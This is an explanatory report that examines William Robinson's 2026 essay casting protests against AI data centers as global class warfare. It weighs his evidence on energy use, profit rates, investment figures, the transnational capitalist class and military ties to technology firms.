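# William Robinson's account of the AI data center fight as global class struggle

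## The essay and the terms it uses

In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is the Newest Frontier of Global Class Warfare* (2026), the sociologist William I. Robinson argues that people who protest against AI data centers are taking part in a worldwide struggle between workers and the owners of capital. A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software, and technology companies are rapidly building very large ones for artificial intelligence. Residents in many countries object to the buildings' water and electricity use, their noise, and their effect on household bills. Robinson fits these complaints, which are usually treated as zoning or utility rate issues, into a Marxist theory of global capitalism that he has worked on since the 1990s.

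### Robinson and the publication of the essay

Robinson has taught at the University of California, Santa Barbara, since 2001 and is now a Distinguished Professor of Sociology there. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, his first degree was in journalism and international studies and included four years of study in Kenya, Nigeria and Costa Rica. He later earned a doctorate in sociology at the University of New Mexico. The Great Transition Initiative's profile *William I. Robinson* mentions earlier work as an investigative journalist in Central America, and activism for immigrant rights and for justice for Palestine. On his website, Robinson calls himself a "scholar-activist" who tries to link his academic work to struggles for social justice, and his essay openly takes a side.

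Robinson's theory is older than the AI boom. He published an article titled "Toward a Global Ruling Class?" in 2000, the book *A Theory of Global Capitalism* in 2004, an article on digital capitalism and the "global police state" in 2018, and the book *Epochal Crisis* in 2025. The essay applies this theory to data centers. It is short and meant for a general audience, but it uses the terms class, capital and accumulation throughout without explaining them.

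Truthout, a reader-funded nonprofit news site, published the essay on 23 June 2026 under the label "News Analysis". ScheerPost, another independent outlet, republished the full text. On 29 July, La Haine published a shortened Spanish version, *Resistencia global al 'boom' de los centros de datos* ("Global resistance to the data center 'boom'"), which drops class warfare from the title. It also strengthens one claim. Robinson writes in English that many corporations, states, schools and hospitals now depend on AI-driven technologies to function, but the Spanish version omits "many" and describes these institutions as unable to function without the technologies.

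The essay first surveys the data center boom continent by continent. Robinson then describes who controls AI and what they do with it, under the heading "Pax Silica and the AI Capital Complex." Pax Silica is a US State Department initiative on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals. The next part covers the protests, and the last discusses state ownership.

### Data centers and the protests against them

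*Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, defines a data center as a facility that houses and runs large computer systems. A data center contains racks of servers, storage, networking equipment and the machinery that keeps everything working. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Energy demand from AI* that the servers use around 60 percent of the electricity.

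AI uses compute, the industry's word for processing power, at two stages. To train a model, engineers run huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjust its internal numbers, which can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for months. The finished model then needs more compute to answer each user's question. Chips and models keep getting more efficient, which alone would reduce electricity use. But more people use AI each year, and newer models take on work that needs far more energy per task. In 2025 these increases outweighed the efficiency gains. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use rose 17 percent for data centers worldwide and 50 percent for those that focus on AI.

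The IEA expects data centers' electricity demand to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3 percent of the world total, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. US data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, 4.4 percent of national consumption.) Robinson cites a nearly identical 2030 figure, 945 terawatt-hours, from a United Nations report, but he presents it as demand from AI development. The IEA's figure covers all data centers, including the many that do no AI work.

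The largest data centers, which the industry calls hyperscale, draw from tens of megawatts to more than a gigawatt, which is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Robinson writes that new ones "generate" a gigawatt, but he evidently means that they consume it. His main illustration is the Stratos Project, a site in Utah. Its developers plan some 60 buildings on 40,000 acres, and at full capacity the complex would draw about 9 gigawatts, twice what the state now uses, according to Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*. The largest US technology companies have set aside $725 billion for capital spending in 2026, most of it for data centers, Tristan Bove reported in Fortune's *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* (2026).

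Opposition grew quickly in the first half of that year. ACLED, which records protests and political violence around the world, counted close to 75 US demonstrations against data centers between January and the May edition of its *United States and Canada Overview* (2026), over 40 percent of them in April. That is a modest number for a country with more than 4,000 data centers in operation and another 3,000 on the way, but the opposition had serious consequences. In Festus, Missouri, a town of 12,000, voters removed all four incumbents on the city council after the council approved a data center. In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 shots into a city councilor's home and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

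Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, reports in *Q1 2026* (2026) that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Fortune (2026), citing the same research, reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over those three months. Robinson also cites protests in Ireland, Chile, Malaysia and several other countries, and more than 100 US proposals for moratoriums, or temporary bans on construction.

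The American protesters came from several political camps. Truthout's *Everybody Hates Data Centers*, an article from earlier in June, describes anarchists, union members, Indigenous organizers and Trump voters working in the same campaigns. Five days before Robinson's essay came out, Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported that a conservative group, Humans First, was organizing a day of protest for 18 July. The group had by then arranged at least 13 rallies in five states. Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) reports the turnout that day as 142 protests in 42 states.

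### Class, capital and accumulation

Marxists sort people by their relation to production. Some own the means of making things, and others must sell their labor to those owners. In a bakery, for example, the owner has the shop, the ovens and the money for flour, while her four bakers own none of it and work for wages. If she spends $600 a day on flour, rent and wear on the ovens and $400 on wages, and sells the bread for $1,200, she keeps the remaining $200 as profit.

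Karl Marx wrote this circuit as M–C–M′. Money (M, here $1,000) buys commodities (C, including the flour and the bakers' capacity to work), and the sale of the product brings back more money than went in (M′, here $1,200). Capital is wealth that someone sends through this circuit to end up with more, so an oven that a family uses to bake its own bread is not capital.

Accumulation happens when the owner puts her profit back into the business, such as by buying a second oven and hiring a fifth baker. If she reinvests everything and keeps earning 20 percent, her $1,000 becomes $1,200, then $1,440, then $1,728, and she needs more customers each time. Competition pushes her to reinvest, since a rival who expands and buys better ovens can undercut her. Much of Robinson's wider theory concerns overaccumulation, which occurs when owners have more capital than they can profitably invest.

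The bakers and the owner have opposite interests in how that $1,200 is divided. If wages rise by $50 and nothing else changes, profit falls to $150. Class struggle is the resulting contest over pay, hours, the pace of work, and whether the owner may buy a kneading machine and dismiss two of the four bakers. A strike is its open form, but a baker who quietly refuses overtime also takes part, even if she has never heard the term.

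Class in the Marxist sense depends on how people make their living, not on their income or taste. American commentators often use "working class" for people without a college degree, or for people with modest pay and a certain way of life. To a Marxist, an airline pilot who lives on a $300,000 salary is working class, and the owner of a struggling corner shop who clears $30,000 a year is not, because she lives off her own business. Many people are hard to classify, such as a software engineer whose company shares are worth more than his house, and Marxists disagree about where to put senior managers and small proprietors. These hard cases matter for data centers because a rural county that hosts one will have farmers who own their land, landlords, retirees and shopkeepers as well as wage earners.

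Robinson applies the bakery example to the whole world. At the top he puts a transnational capitalist class, which he defined in an essay for the website Resilience as the owners and managers of transnational corporations. He sets it against the "working and popular classes", a phrase common on the Latin American left, where "popular classes" includes peasants, informal workers and the poor as well as wage earners. He also says the owners have structural power, which comes from other people's dependence on them and doesn't require them to give orders. For example, a council will hesitate to tax the only bakery in town even if the owner never asks it not to.

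### The argument in six steps

Robinson does not number his claims, but they form a chain:

1. Economies and states come to depend on AI.
2. A bloc of technology, finance and military capital controls AI and gains power from that dependence.
3. The bloc expands by taking land, energy and minerals around the world.
4. AI in the bloc's hands weakens workers.
5. People who resist data centers are resisting that bloc.
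6. Their resistance is therefore working-class struggle.

Step 1 is largely factual. Robinson cites a Stanford University survey in which 78 percent of organizations reported using AI in 2024, up from 55 percent a year earlier, and a forecast of $2.5 trillion in worldwide AI spending for 2026. He infers dependence from use, but a firm can use a tool without depending on it.

Step 2 relies more on interpretation. Anyone can look up who owns the large AI companies and which of them sell to armed forces, but whether the companies, their investors and the military form a single "bloc" and a new ruling class depends a good deal on one's theory. Robinson describes the bloc as Silicon Valley, Wall Street and the Pentagon. The best-known person he cites is Joe Biden, who warned of a "tech industrial complex" and an emerging oligarchy in his farewell address as president in January 2025. The warning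 gives Robinson's view some support, but it does not establish that the three groups act together.

Step 3 also has a factual part, the demand for electricity, water and land. Robinson reports that 517 of 809 planned US data centers are in places that had drought in the past year. Calling the expansion "predatory", or classing it as extractivism (growth that takes resources from places that keep little of the gain), is a judgment about who benefits. He then goes much further, calling this demand for resources "the big picture" behind events in Venezuela and Iran, the civil wars in Congo and Sudan, and immigration enforcement in American cities. He offers no argument for this claim, which may be the largest in the essay.

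In step 4, Robinson argues that AI takes the skill out of work, makes jobs insecure and replaces workers. Researchers can already measure some of these effects, but the "jobs apocalypse" he expects is a forecast. His one concrete case is a report on data workers, the people who label data or rate answers for AI systems. Some of those who worked on ChatGPT earned so little that they were homeless. Workers' Voice's *Struggles intensify against AI data centers* (2026), an article by a US socialist group, traces the underlying idea to Marx, who held that machinery in a class society gives the rulers new weapons against workers. On this view, machinery harms workers because of who owns it. The kneading machine threatens the four bakers because it belongs to someone else, but if they owned the shop together, they could use it to go home earlier.

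Most of the essay's argument goes into these four steps. Robinson covers steps 5 and 6 in one sentence: "Seen in this light," he writes, the escalating resistance to data centers "constitutes working class struggle from below." He then documents protests in many countries, but the protesters are residents, citizens, activists and graduating students, and he does not say what work they do or what they own. Step 5 is an interpretation of what the protesters are up against, and he asserts step 6 without arguing for it. He also narrows his terms, from the "working and popular classes" who are the victims of AI in step 4 to the working class alone in step 6.

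The last two steps can be false even if the first four are true. The first four concern the companies and their power, and facts about the companies can't establish who the protesters are or what they want. Conversely, a resident whose well has run dry or whose electricity bill has doubled has a sound complaint whether or not a ruling bloc exists.

Step 5 fails wherever people oppose a data center without opposing the bloc behind it. A homeowner who would accept the same data center two counties away objects to its location. Other opponents object to the technology. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Bove that some people now oppose data centers because they see stopping them as the way to stop AI development. Someone with that aim would object just as much to a state-run AI industry as to a private one.

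Step 6 needs a further premise. Suppose the bakery's neighbors campaign against its smoke. They oppose the owner, and she will lose money if they win, but they are not her bakers, and one of them may own the laundry next door. The premise that makes their campaign working-class struggle could be that most of the neighbors are workers acting on interests they share as workers, which a survey could confirm or refute. It could also be that any popular fight against capital counts, whoever wages it. That would make step 6 true almost by definition, and it would include the rancher who sues a developer to protect the value of his land. Robinson does not commit himself to either premise.

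The earlier article in Truthout is more cautious here. It describes the mixed coalitions against data centers as a chance to build a shared understanding of class oppression, which suggests that the protesters do not have one yet. Robinson could reply that people can wage a class struggle without knowing it, as the baker does when she refuses overtime. But unlike the baker, who is resisting her own employer, people who live near a data center usually do not work for its owner.

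## Surplus capital as the cause of the building boom

The Truthout essay describes the data center boom at length but barely explains why investors are paying for it. Robinson had explained this three months earlier in *The New Capital Complex* (2026), subtitled "Pax Silica and the Embryonic Fascist State", published on the website The Philosophical Salon on 16 March. He argues that the owners of capital have accumulated more than they can profitably invest, so they push into new outlets. He gives AI the largest role, although weapons, policing and financial speculation also absorb some of the surplus.

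If Robinson is right, the boom depends less on what AI can do than on poor investment prospects elsewhere, and investors would be looking for somewhere to put their money even if chatbots didn't exist.

### More profit at a lower rate

Suppose the bakery's owner reinvests her profit until every household in town buys her bread. Another oven would bake loaves she can't sell, so her profit sits in the bank until she finds another use for it, such as opening a laundry or lending to a neighbor. Overaccumulation is the same problem across a whole economy. Many Marxists add that owners make it worse by holding down wages, because workers then have less to spend.

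Robinson connects overaccumulation to a long fall in the rate of profit, which is a year's profit divided by the capital that earned it. If all the firms in a country earn 20 on capital of 100, the rate is 20 percent. If they earn 40 on 400 a generation later, total profit has doubled, but the rate has halved to 10 percent. The additional 300 of capital brought in only 20 more profit, a return of less than 7 percent. Owners now have twice as much profit to reinvest each year, but less reason to reinvest it where they did before.

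Marx's explanation for such a fall starts from his view that only labor creates new value. Competition makes firms spend more on machines relative to wages, so capital grows faster than the source of profit. In the example, the first 100 of capital might consist of 50 for machines and materials and 50 for wages, and the later 400 of 300 and 100. If owners make 40 of profit for every 100 they pay in wages, their profits are 20 and then 40. With *s* for profit, *c* for machines and materials and *v* for wages, the rate is:

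*r* = *s* / (*c* + *v*) = (*s*/*v*) / (*c*/*v* + 1)

The ratio *c*/*v*, which Marxists call the organic composition of capital, rises from 1 to 3, and the rate of profit falls from 20 percent (0.4/2) to 10 percent (0.4/4). If owners also doubled *s*/*v* to 0.8, through longer hours or lower pay, the rate would return to 20 percent. Cheaper machines would also raise it. Marx therefore described a tendency that other forces can offset, sometimes for decades. Mainstream economists reject his premise about labor, but they also expect returns to fall when capital grows much faster than the workforce and technology does not improve.

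Robinson calls the combination of a falling rate of profit and rising total profit "a key sign of capitalist breakdown". That goes too far, since an economy could continue indefinitely at a profit rate of 10 percent. Michael Roberts, a Marxist economist who has long defended the theory of the falling rate, places the danger later. In a 2021 passage reproduced in *Profit-rate*, dyrehaugen's collection of online notes, he writes that a slump comes when total profits also start to fall.

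### Whether the rate of profit has fallen

Robinson's main evidence is a 2011 study that found returns on assets and on invested capital were less than a third of their 1965 levels. The study is probably the Shift Index, a set of business measures from the consulting firm Deloitte. Wladawsky-Berger (2012), summarizing the November 2011 edition, reports that US companies' return on assets was 75 percent lower than in 1965. The next edition, *Success or struggle* (Hagel, Brown and colleagues, 2013), gives the return on assets as 4.1 percent in 1965 and 0.9 percent in 2012. Over that period, companies' net income grew by 3.96 percent a year, while their assets grew by 6.38 percent.

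That looks like the invented example, but the measure has a serious flaw for Robinson's purpose. It counts all assets, including cash and loans, and covers banks, which earn low returns on enormous assets. If a manufacturer earns 10 on assets of 100 and a bank earns 1 on assets of 100, together they earn 5.5 percent. If the bank's assets and profit then grow tenfold, the combined return drops to about 1.8 percent, although neither business has become less profitable. Hagel and colleagues acknowledge that the growth of finance explains some of the increase in assets, but they can't say how much because the data don't allow a consistent breakdown over the decades.

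The official US figures avoid this problem. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Returns for Domestic Nonfinancial Business* (2026) leaves out financial companies and divides operating surplus, mainly profit plus interest, by the value of produced assets such as buildings and equipment. This return, measured before tax, peaked at 13.6 percent in 1965 and 1966 and was 10.7 percent in 2024. That is a fall of about a fifth, far less than two-thirds, and it is measured from an unusually high starting point.

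Robinson also writes that the rate has continued to decline since the 2008 financial crisis, but on the official measure it has risen. It fell from 8.4 percent in 2008 to 7.5 percent in 2009, then reached 11.4 percent in 2021, the highest since 1970.

The figures for the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications, film and data processing, fit his description much better. Its operating surplus rose from $277 billion in 2010 to $414 billion in 2024, while its rate of return fell from 15.5 to 10.9 percent. But much AI investment goes into this sector, and investors seeking better returns would have little reason to choose one where returns were already falling.

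According to Wladawsky-Berger, Deloitte's Shift Index attributes the low returns to customers who can easily compare prices and to skilled employees who can demand higher pay. This explanation is also awkward for Robinson, because he uses the number in an argument about capital's growing power over workers, while Deloitte thought companies were losing power to some of their employees.

Robinson's other evidence shows that companies have plenty of money, but not that they have nowhere to invest it. He reports that US companies other than banks held $6.9 trillion in cash in 2024. Firms keep cash to pay wages and taxes, buy competitors and survive a bad year. Hagel and colleagues saw growing cash piles partly as a sign of caution. The total would mean more if Robinson compared it with the size of the companies' business.

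He adds that US corporate profits reached a record $3.4 trillion (an annual rate) in the third quarter of 2025. Profits in a narrower FRED series, *Corporate profits with inventory valuation adjustments*, which covers only the domestic business of nonfinancial companies, fell from $2.91 trillion in 2024 to $2.73 trillion in 2025.

Marxist economists who calculate a world rate of profit tend to find a long decline. *Measuring the World Rate of Profit* (2026) finds one in a sample of 32 countries, using several definitions of profit. Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, cites two earlier studies with similar results, one by Roberts on the G20 countries since 1950 and another by Esteban Maito on 14 countries since the 19th century. Maito also found periods of partial recovery. These economists often count only the labor and industries they consider productive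 in Marx's sense, so their rates can differ from official ones even when both are based on the same accounts.

But even Roberts calculated that the US rate rose by 34 percent between 1982 and 1997, then fell by about 15 percent by 2021. In *Global profits*, Roberts (2026) reports that profitability in the productive part of the US economy has risen since 2020. Total profits in the major economies grew by 7.7 percent a year in the first half of the 2020s, against 3.9 percent in the 2010s. He attributes the US recovery to a sharp drop in workers' share of national income, which corresponds to a higher *s*/*v* in the formula above.

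The rate of return on capital is lower than it was in the mid-1960s by most measures. Robinson makes the stronger claim that it was still falling as the AI boom began, but the evidence for this is poor, at least for the country receiving most of the private investment.

### How much growth comes from AI

In the Truthout essay, Robinson writes that investment in digital technologies accounted for nearly 100 percent of US economic growth in 2025. The figure probably comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up only 4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of its growth (Fortune, 2025). Furman added that the economy would probably still have grown without that investment. The Catalan newspaper Ara (2025) gave his figure as 98 percent in a headline, but correctly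 as 92 percent in the article.

A half-year figure is a poor guide to the full year. Gizmodo reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put AI-related investment's share at 39 percent for the third quarter.

Imports make a bigger difference. GDP measures production inside a country, so statisticians add up what households, firms, the government and foreign customers spend, then subtract imports. If a company spends an extra $100 million on a data center and $75 million of that buys servers from Asia, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $75 million, so GDP rises by only $25 million. That proportion is realistic, since TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* puts imported parts at roughly 75 percent of a data center's cost.

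Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, concluded that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* argues that this estimate misses part of AI's contribution, and Goldman's own analysts had earlier found that official statistics undercount it. In September 2025, Fortune reported the analysts' estimate that AI had added $160 billion to the US economy since 2022, of which measured GDP captured only $45 billion.

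A later estimate falls between these extremes. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board calculated that AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent growth in the first quarter of 2026, or about a third, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The contribution would have been larger without imports, since net imports of computers and parts alone took 0.45 points off growth.

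Robinson therefore can't use US growth to show how far AI has taken over the American economy. But this doesn't refute his theory of surplus capital, which concerns capital worldwide, because money that pays for a Taiwanese chip has still gone into AI.

Robinson writes that the expansion of AI infrastructure in 2025 represented nearly 3 percent of world GDP, but his other figures imply a much smaller share. He cites a forecast of $2.5 trillion in AI spending for 2026, 44 percent more than the year before, which implies about $1.74 trillion in 2025. That is about 1.5 percent of world GDP, which he puts at $117 trillion in his essay in The Philosophical Salon. Even the 2026 forecast is only 2.1 percent of that GDP, and it covers all AI spending, not just infrastructure.

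Robinson also says that annual US investment in "AI-driven technologies" rose from $17 billion in 1970 to $1.5 trillion by early 2026. Hardly any of the 1970 money can have gone into AI. The series apparently counts all computers, software and related equipment, so it shows the long rise of investment in digital technology, including the recent AI boom.

### Other explanations for the boom

According to Timcke, private investment in AI worldwide more than doubled in 2025 to $344.7 billion, of which $285.9 billion was in the United States. Microsoft, Google and Meta each committed between $60 billion and $100 billion to AI infrastructure for 2024 to 2027.

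The companies may be building because they expect customers to pay for it. Timcke reports that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had annual revenue of $5 billion when investors valued it at about $61 billion in 2025. By mid-2026 its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. A company whose sales grow that quickly has an ordinary reason to want more computers. But the consulting firm Bain estimates that the industry will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to make the buildout profitable, according to the AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*. That is more than the combined 2024 revenue of Amazon, Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

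Competition could produce the boom without a surplus of capital, even if the companies expected to lose money on it. Suppose two firms can each spend 10 on data centers to win a market worth 15. A firm that builds alone gains 5. If both build, they split the market and each loses 2.5. But a firm that stays out while its rival builds loses its existing customers, worth 4. Each firm does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and both lose money. Liberation News' *The nationwide fight against AI data centers*, a socialist account of the same protests, explains the boom in roughly this way, as a race to dominate AI and then raise profits by eliminating millions of jobs.

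Many critics call the boom a bubble, in which investors pay high prices because they expect others to pay still more. Timcke's article in the journal *tripleC* combines this idea with Marx's theory and comes closest to an academic version of Robinson's argument. Timcke regards AI investment as a response to crisis and doubts that it can restore profits. He argues that developers spend huge sums to train a model but can then serve each additional user for almost nothing. Competition pushes prices toward that low cost, so developers struggle to recover their training costs. Investors cover the losses in the hope of profits that may never arrive.

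The claim that requests cost almost nothing conflicts with Timcke's own report that OpenAI loses money on each one. Answering users takes a great deal of computing, and companies are building many of the data centers for that purpose. His valuation figures are also mixed evidence. Anthropic's valuation rose about sixteenfold in little more than a year, to $965 billion, faster than its revenue, but a business without customers would not be expected to increase its revenue ninefold. Timcke describes his figures on capital intensity as consistent with Marx's theory, not as proof of it.

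Timcke and Roberts also differ on how automation affects profit. Timcke argues that replacing workers with machines removes the source of profit. Roberts thinks the US rate of profit may rise further if AI lets companies cut their wage bills by shedding labor. In the formula, automation raises both *c*/*v*, which lowers the rate, and *s*/*v*, which raises it. Marx's theory alone does not determine which effect will be larger.

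Rivalry between states is another motive. Timcke treats AI investment partly as an American attempt to hold on to dominance, drawing on the historian Giovanni Arrighi, who argued that a declining world power shifts from production toward finance. Governments that see AI as a matter of national security may want data centers at home even if the centers lose money. This motive fits poorly with Robinson's theory, in which the main actor is a capitalist class that operates across borders. It also explains state-backed projects better than it explains Amazon's, since Amazon's shareholders have no obvious interest in losing money for their country.

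### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Several of these causes can operate at once. Surplus capital can inflate a bubble, for instance, and Robinson treats speculation as a symptom of overaccumulation. But the causes imply different things about when companies start and stop building.

The timing so far counts against surplus capital as the main cause. If low returns push capital into new outlets, the push should have been strongest around 2009, when the official US rate was 7.5 percent. But the AI boom took off after 2022, when the rate was close to 11 percent. Robinson could answer that the surplus went elsewhere until AI became available. He notes that shadow banking, or lending outside the ordinary banking system, grew from 150 percent of world GDP in 2008 to 225 percent in 2024. That answer is reasonable, but it means that advances in AI, not the surplus, explain the boom's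 timing.

Disappointing returns would test the other motives. Companies that build for expected profit should cancel projects as soon as demand looks weak, while companies in a race should hold on until their rivals retreat. State-backed projects could continue through years of losses. The AI Now Institute notes that Microsoft has already pulled back from several data center projects, which suggests that it still judges some of them on their individual prospects. In a bubble, many finished data centers would probably stand idle while their owners looked for new investors.

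If owners have too much capital, they should compete to lend it, which would make borrowing cheap. If AI companies are instead drawing money away from other good uses, they should have to pay more for it. US interest rates were much higher in 2023 and 2024, as the boom accelerated, than in the 2010s. This is only weak evidence against a surplus, because the Federal Reserve had raised rates to fight inflation.

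Borrowing has become more important as the boom has grown. Haver Analytics' *Viewpoints* (2026) argues that who holds the debt matters most, and rejects the popular comparison with the internet bubble of the late 1990s because companies borrowed heavily to build then. But the AI Now Institute describes a growing reliance on private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. Timcke adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors cover their negative cash flow with repeated funding rounds. Firms that spend more than they take in have no surplus of their own to invest, so if surplus capital pays for their computers, it must belong to their lenders and shareholders.

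## The transnational capitalist class and its hold on AI

In Robinson's theory, the big lenders and shareholders behind the AI boom belong to a transnational capitalist class that has come to dominate the world economy. He argues that an alliance of technology companies, financial firms and the military and policing industries now leads this class. He thinks control of AI gives this alliance, which this report calls the AI capital bloc, power over governments as well as workers.

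### Who belongs to the class

*Towards A Global Ruling Class?* (Robinson and Harris, 2000) defines the transnational capitalist class as the part of the world bourgeoisie (the Marxist term for the owners of capital) that "represents transnational capital". Its members own the world's leading means of production through transnational corporations and private financial institutions.

Whether capital is transnational depends on the circuit it moves through. If the bakery's owner sells frozen loaves abroad, she is still a national capitalist. She becomes a transnational one when she mills flour in Romania, bakes in Mexico and raises money from funds in London and Singapore, because her profit no longer depends on any one country.

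Being rich is not enough to belong to the transnational capitalist class. A landlord with $300 million of apartment buildings in Ohio does not qualify, because her income depends on Ohio rents. The class includes owners of mines, banks and food companies as well as big tech. The line between this class and national business elites is harder to draw. A Utah builder who lives off local contracts belongs to a national elite, even if he pours concrete for a data center with investors from five countries.

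Leslie Sklair, a sociologist who helped develop the idea, defines the class more broadly than Robinson and Harris do. In *Democracy and the transnational capitalist class*, Sklair (2002) includes four groups: the people who own and control major corporations and their local affiliates, globalizing bureaucrats and politicians, globalizing professionals, and consumerist elites. A minister who opens his country to foreign cloud companies can therefore be a member without owning any capital, while under Robinson and Harris's definition he only serves the class.

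Robinson's 2004 book *A Theory of Global Capitalism* adds a "transnational state", made up of bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the parts of national governments that the transnational capitalist class has captured. William Carroll objects in *Rethinking the Transnational Capitalist Class* that no such state has a monopoly on force, and that the international bodies mostly exercise power that national governments lend them.

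Carroll, a Canadian sociologist, accepts that a transnational class is forming but thinks Robinson exaggerates how far it has developed. Most capitalists invest in one country, and most large companies still have a clear home country. He cites a study that found only nine of the Fortune 500 corporations had balanced sales across North America, Europe and Asia in 2002. By 2012 the number was twelve.

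Marxists also distinguish between people who share an economic position and people who recognize their common interests and act on them together. Carroll finds good evidence that transnational owners share a position, but much less that they act together. One indicator of joint action is how many directors sit on the boards of two or more companies, since they can carry plans between companies. Researchers who mapped these ties among five million corporations found mostly national networks. The cross-border networks clustered by region, with Europe at the center and few members from poorer countries. That research predates the AI boom, but Robinson does not offer a newer map.

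### Shares and the people who own them

In Robinson's account, the AI capital bloc is more tightly connected than the transnational capitalist class as a whole. He writes in his essay for The Philosophical Salon that giant financial firms own more than half of the leading technology companies. He counts 33 firms that each managed at least $1 trillion in 2022, up from 17 in 2017. Together they controlled more than $83 trillion, which he compares with world GDP that year.

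Most of these holdings belong to the asset managers' clients, so it is wrong to say that the managers "own" them. If a pension fund pays a manager a yearly fee of 0.1 percent to invest $1 billion in technology shares, and the shares rise by 10 percent, the fund gains $100 million and the manager collects about $1 million. The fund's members depend on those shares for their retirement. Much of the money that asset managers invest does belong to rich people, but the managers' size does not show how much.

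But the manager often votes the shares and can use those votes to influence who runs the company. Robinson is therefore right to speak of control, though it has limits. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds Meta shares with extra voting rights, so outside funds can't outvote him however many ordinary shares they manage.

The comparison with GDP is also misleading, because assets are measured at a given moment and GDP measures what people produce over a year. In a town whose residents produce $10 million a year and own houses, shops and savings worth $50 million, a firm that manages $8 million of the savings would handle 16 percent of the town's wealth. Comparing the $8 million with a year's production would make the firm appear to control 80 percent of the economy.

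The $83 trillion is better compared with Robinson's own figure for the world's total assets, $1.7 quadrillion in 2024, of which $620 trillion were material assets such as buildings and machines. It equals about 5 percent of the total, or 13 percent of the material part, which is still a great deal for 33 firms to manage, although the $83 trillion figure comes from two years earlier.

Individual deals show the connection between technology and finance more clearly. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes the $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers by a group that included the chip designer Nvidia, Microsoft, the asset manager BlackRock, Elon Musk's xAI, and MGX, a mostly state-owned Abu Dhabi investment company. These investors share a direct interest in filling the data centers with paying customers.

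The deal also crosses borders, as Robinson's theory requires, but American technology companies are mostly American-owned. Carroll reports that US investors held an average of 84 percent of the shares in the 50 largest US companies. He takes that figure from the political economist Sean Starrs, who concluded in 2017 that an American capitalist class still exists and relies on its own government.

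### Military and police contracts

According to Phenomenal World, the Pentagon once financed much of Silicon Valley's research and now relies on its companies for surveillance, cloud computing, robotics and AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. A month later the US Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of software and services from the data analysis company Palantir over ten years.

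Palantir fits Robinson's description best. He notes that its chief executive, Alex Karp, has promoted the software's use in finding and killing people, and that the Israeli military has used Palantir technology in Gaza and Lebanon. The company also works for the bloc's police agencies. In April 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement awarded it about $30 million for software to track people for deportation.

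Robinson makes a much stronger claim when he says that investment worldwide is shifting to AI-driven militarization. The Pentagon's budget includes $13.4 billion for AI, according to Phenomenal World. That is less than 2 percent of the $725 billion in capital spending that the largest US technology companies plan for 2026. Even if those companies received all of it, they would need other customers to pay for nearly everything they are building.

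Robinson has better evidence that military technology itself is attracting money. He reports that investors put more than $19 billion into military start-ups in the second quarter of 2025, three times as much as before. World military spending rose by almost 10 percent in 2024, to $2.72 trillion, but most of that pays for soldiers, fuel and conventional weapons.

Robinson argues that people move between industry and government, citing the Army's decision in 2025 to make the chief executives of leading technology companies lieutenant colonels. The four men were actually the technology chiefs of Palantir and Meta, OpenAI's product chief, and a former research chief of OpenAI, and they joined the Army Reserve as part-time advisers. The appointments still gave people with a financial interest in military sales a role inside the Army. Such moves also predate the Trump administration, which Robinson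 calls an embryonic fascist state. Megan Smith, Barack Obama's third chief technology officer, had been a vice president at Google.

Despite these ties, the companies and the Pentagon do not always act together. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. Robinson's theory allows for disputes between allies, but this one was over the military's use of AI, which is supposed to unite them.

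In 2003, Jerry Harris, Robinson's co-author in 2000, raised a more basic problem. As Carroll summarizes his argument, American arms makers such as Boeing depend so heavily on the US government that their interests differ from those of the transnational capitalist class. Robinson now puts arms makers at the center of the group that leads that class. He could answer that investors from many countries now buy military stocks, but a company with foreign shareholders can still depend on one government for most of its sales.

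Robinson also writes that there is "growing evidence" that police and intelligence agencies are watching data center critics and preparing to treat them as criminals, but he does not name an agency or describe a case. Police have an obvious reason to investigate the shooting at the Indianapolis councilor's home, which is very different from watching people because they speak at a zoning hearing. Internal bulletins, court filings or officers' testimony could establish that such surveillance happens. Without such evidence, the claim remains an allegation, though the agencies clearly have the means.

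### From use to dependence

In the Truthout essay, Robinson (2026) attributes the structural power of AI's owners to other people's dependence on the technology.

A supplier's power over its customers depends on what they would lose by leaving. Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a year for AI software that transcribes doctors' notes. A competitor offers equally good software at the same price, but moving the records and retraining the staff would cost $30,000. The current supplier can charge almost $130,000 in the first year before switching would save the hospital money. The supplier would have to charge less if the doctors could easily go back to typing, and could charge much more if it had no competitor and the hospital had dismissed its typists.

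Robinson's main evidence is the Stanford report's finding that 78 percent of organizations used AI in 2024. He adds that the share was similar around the world, from 72 percent in Asia-Pacific to 82 percent in North America. The share using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 33 to 71 percent in a year.

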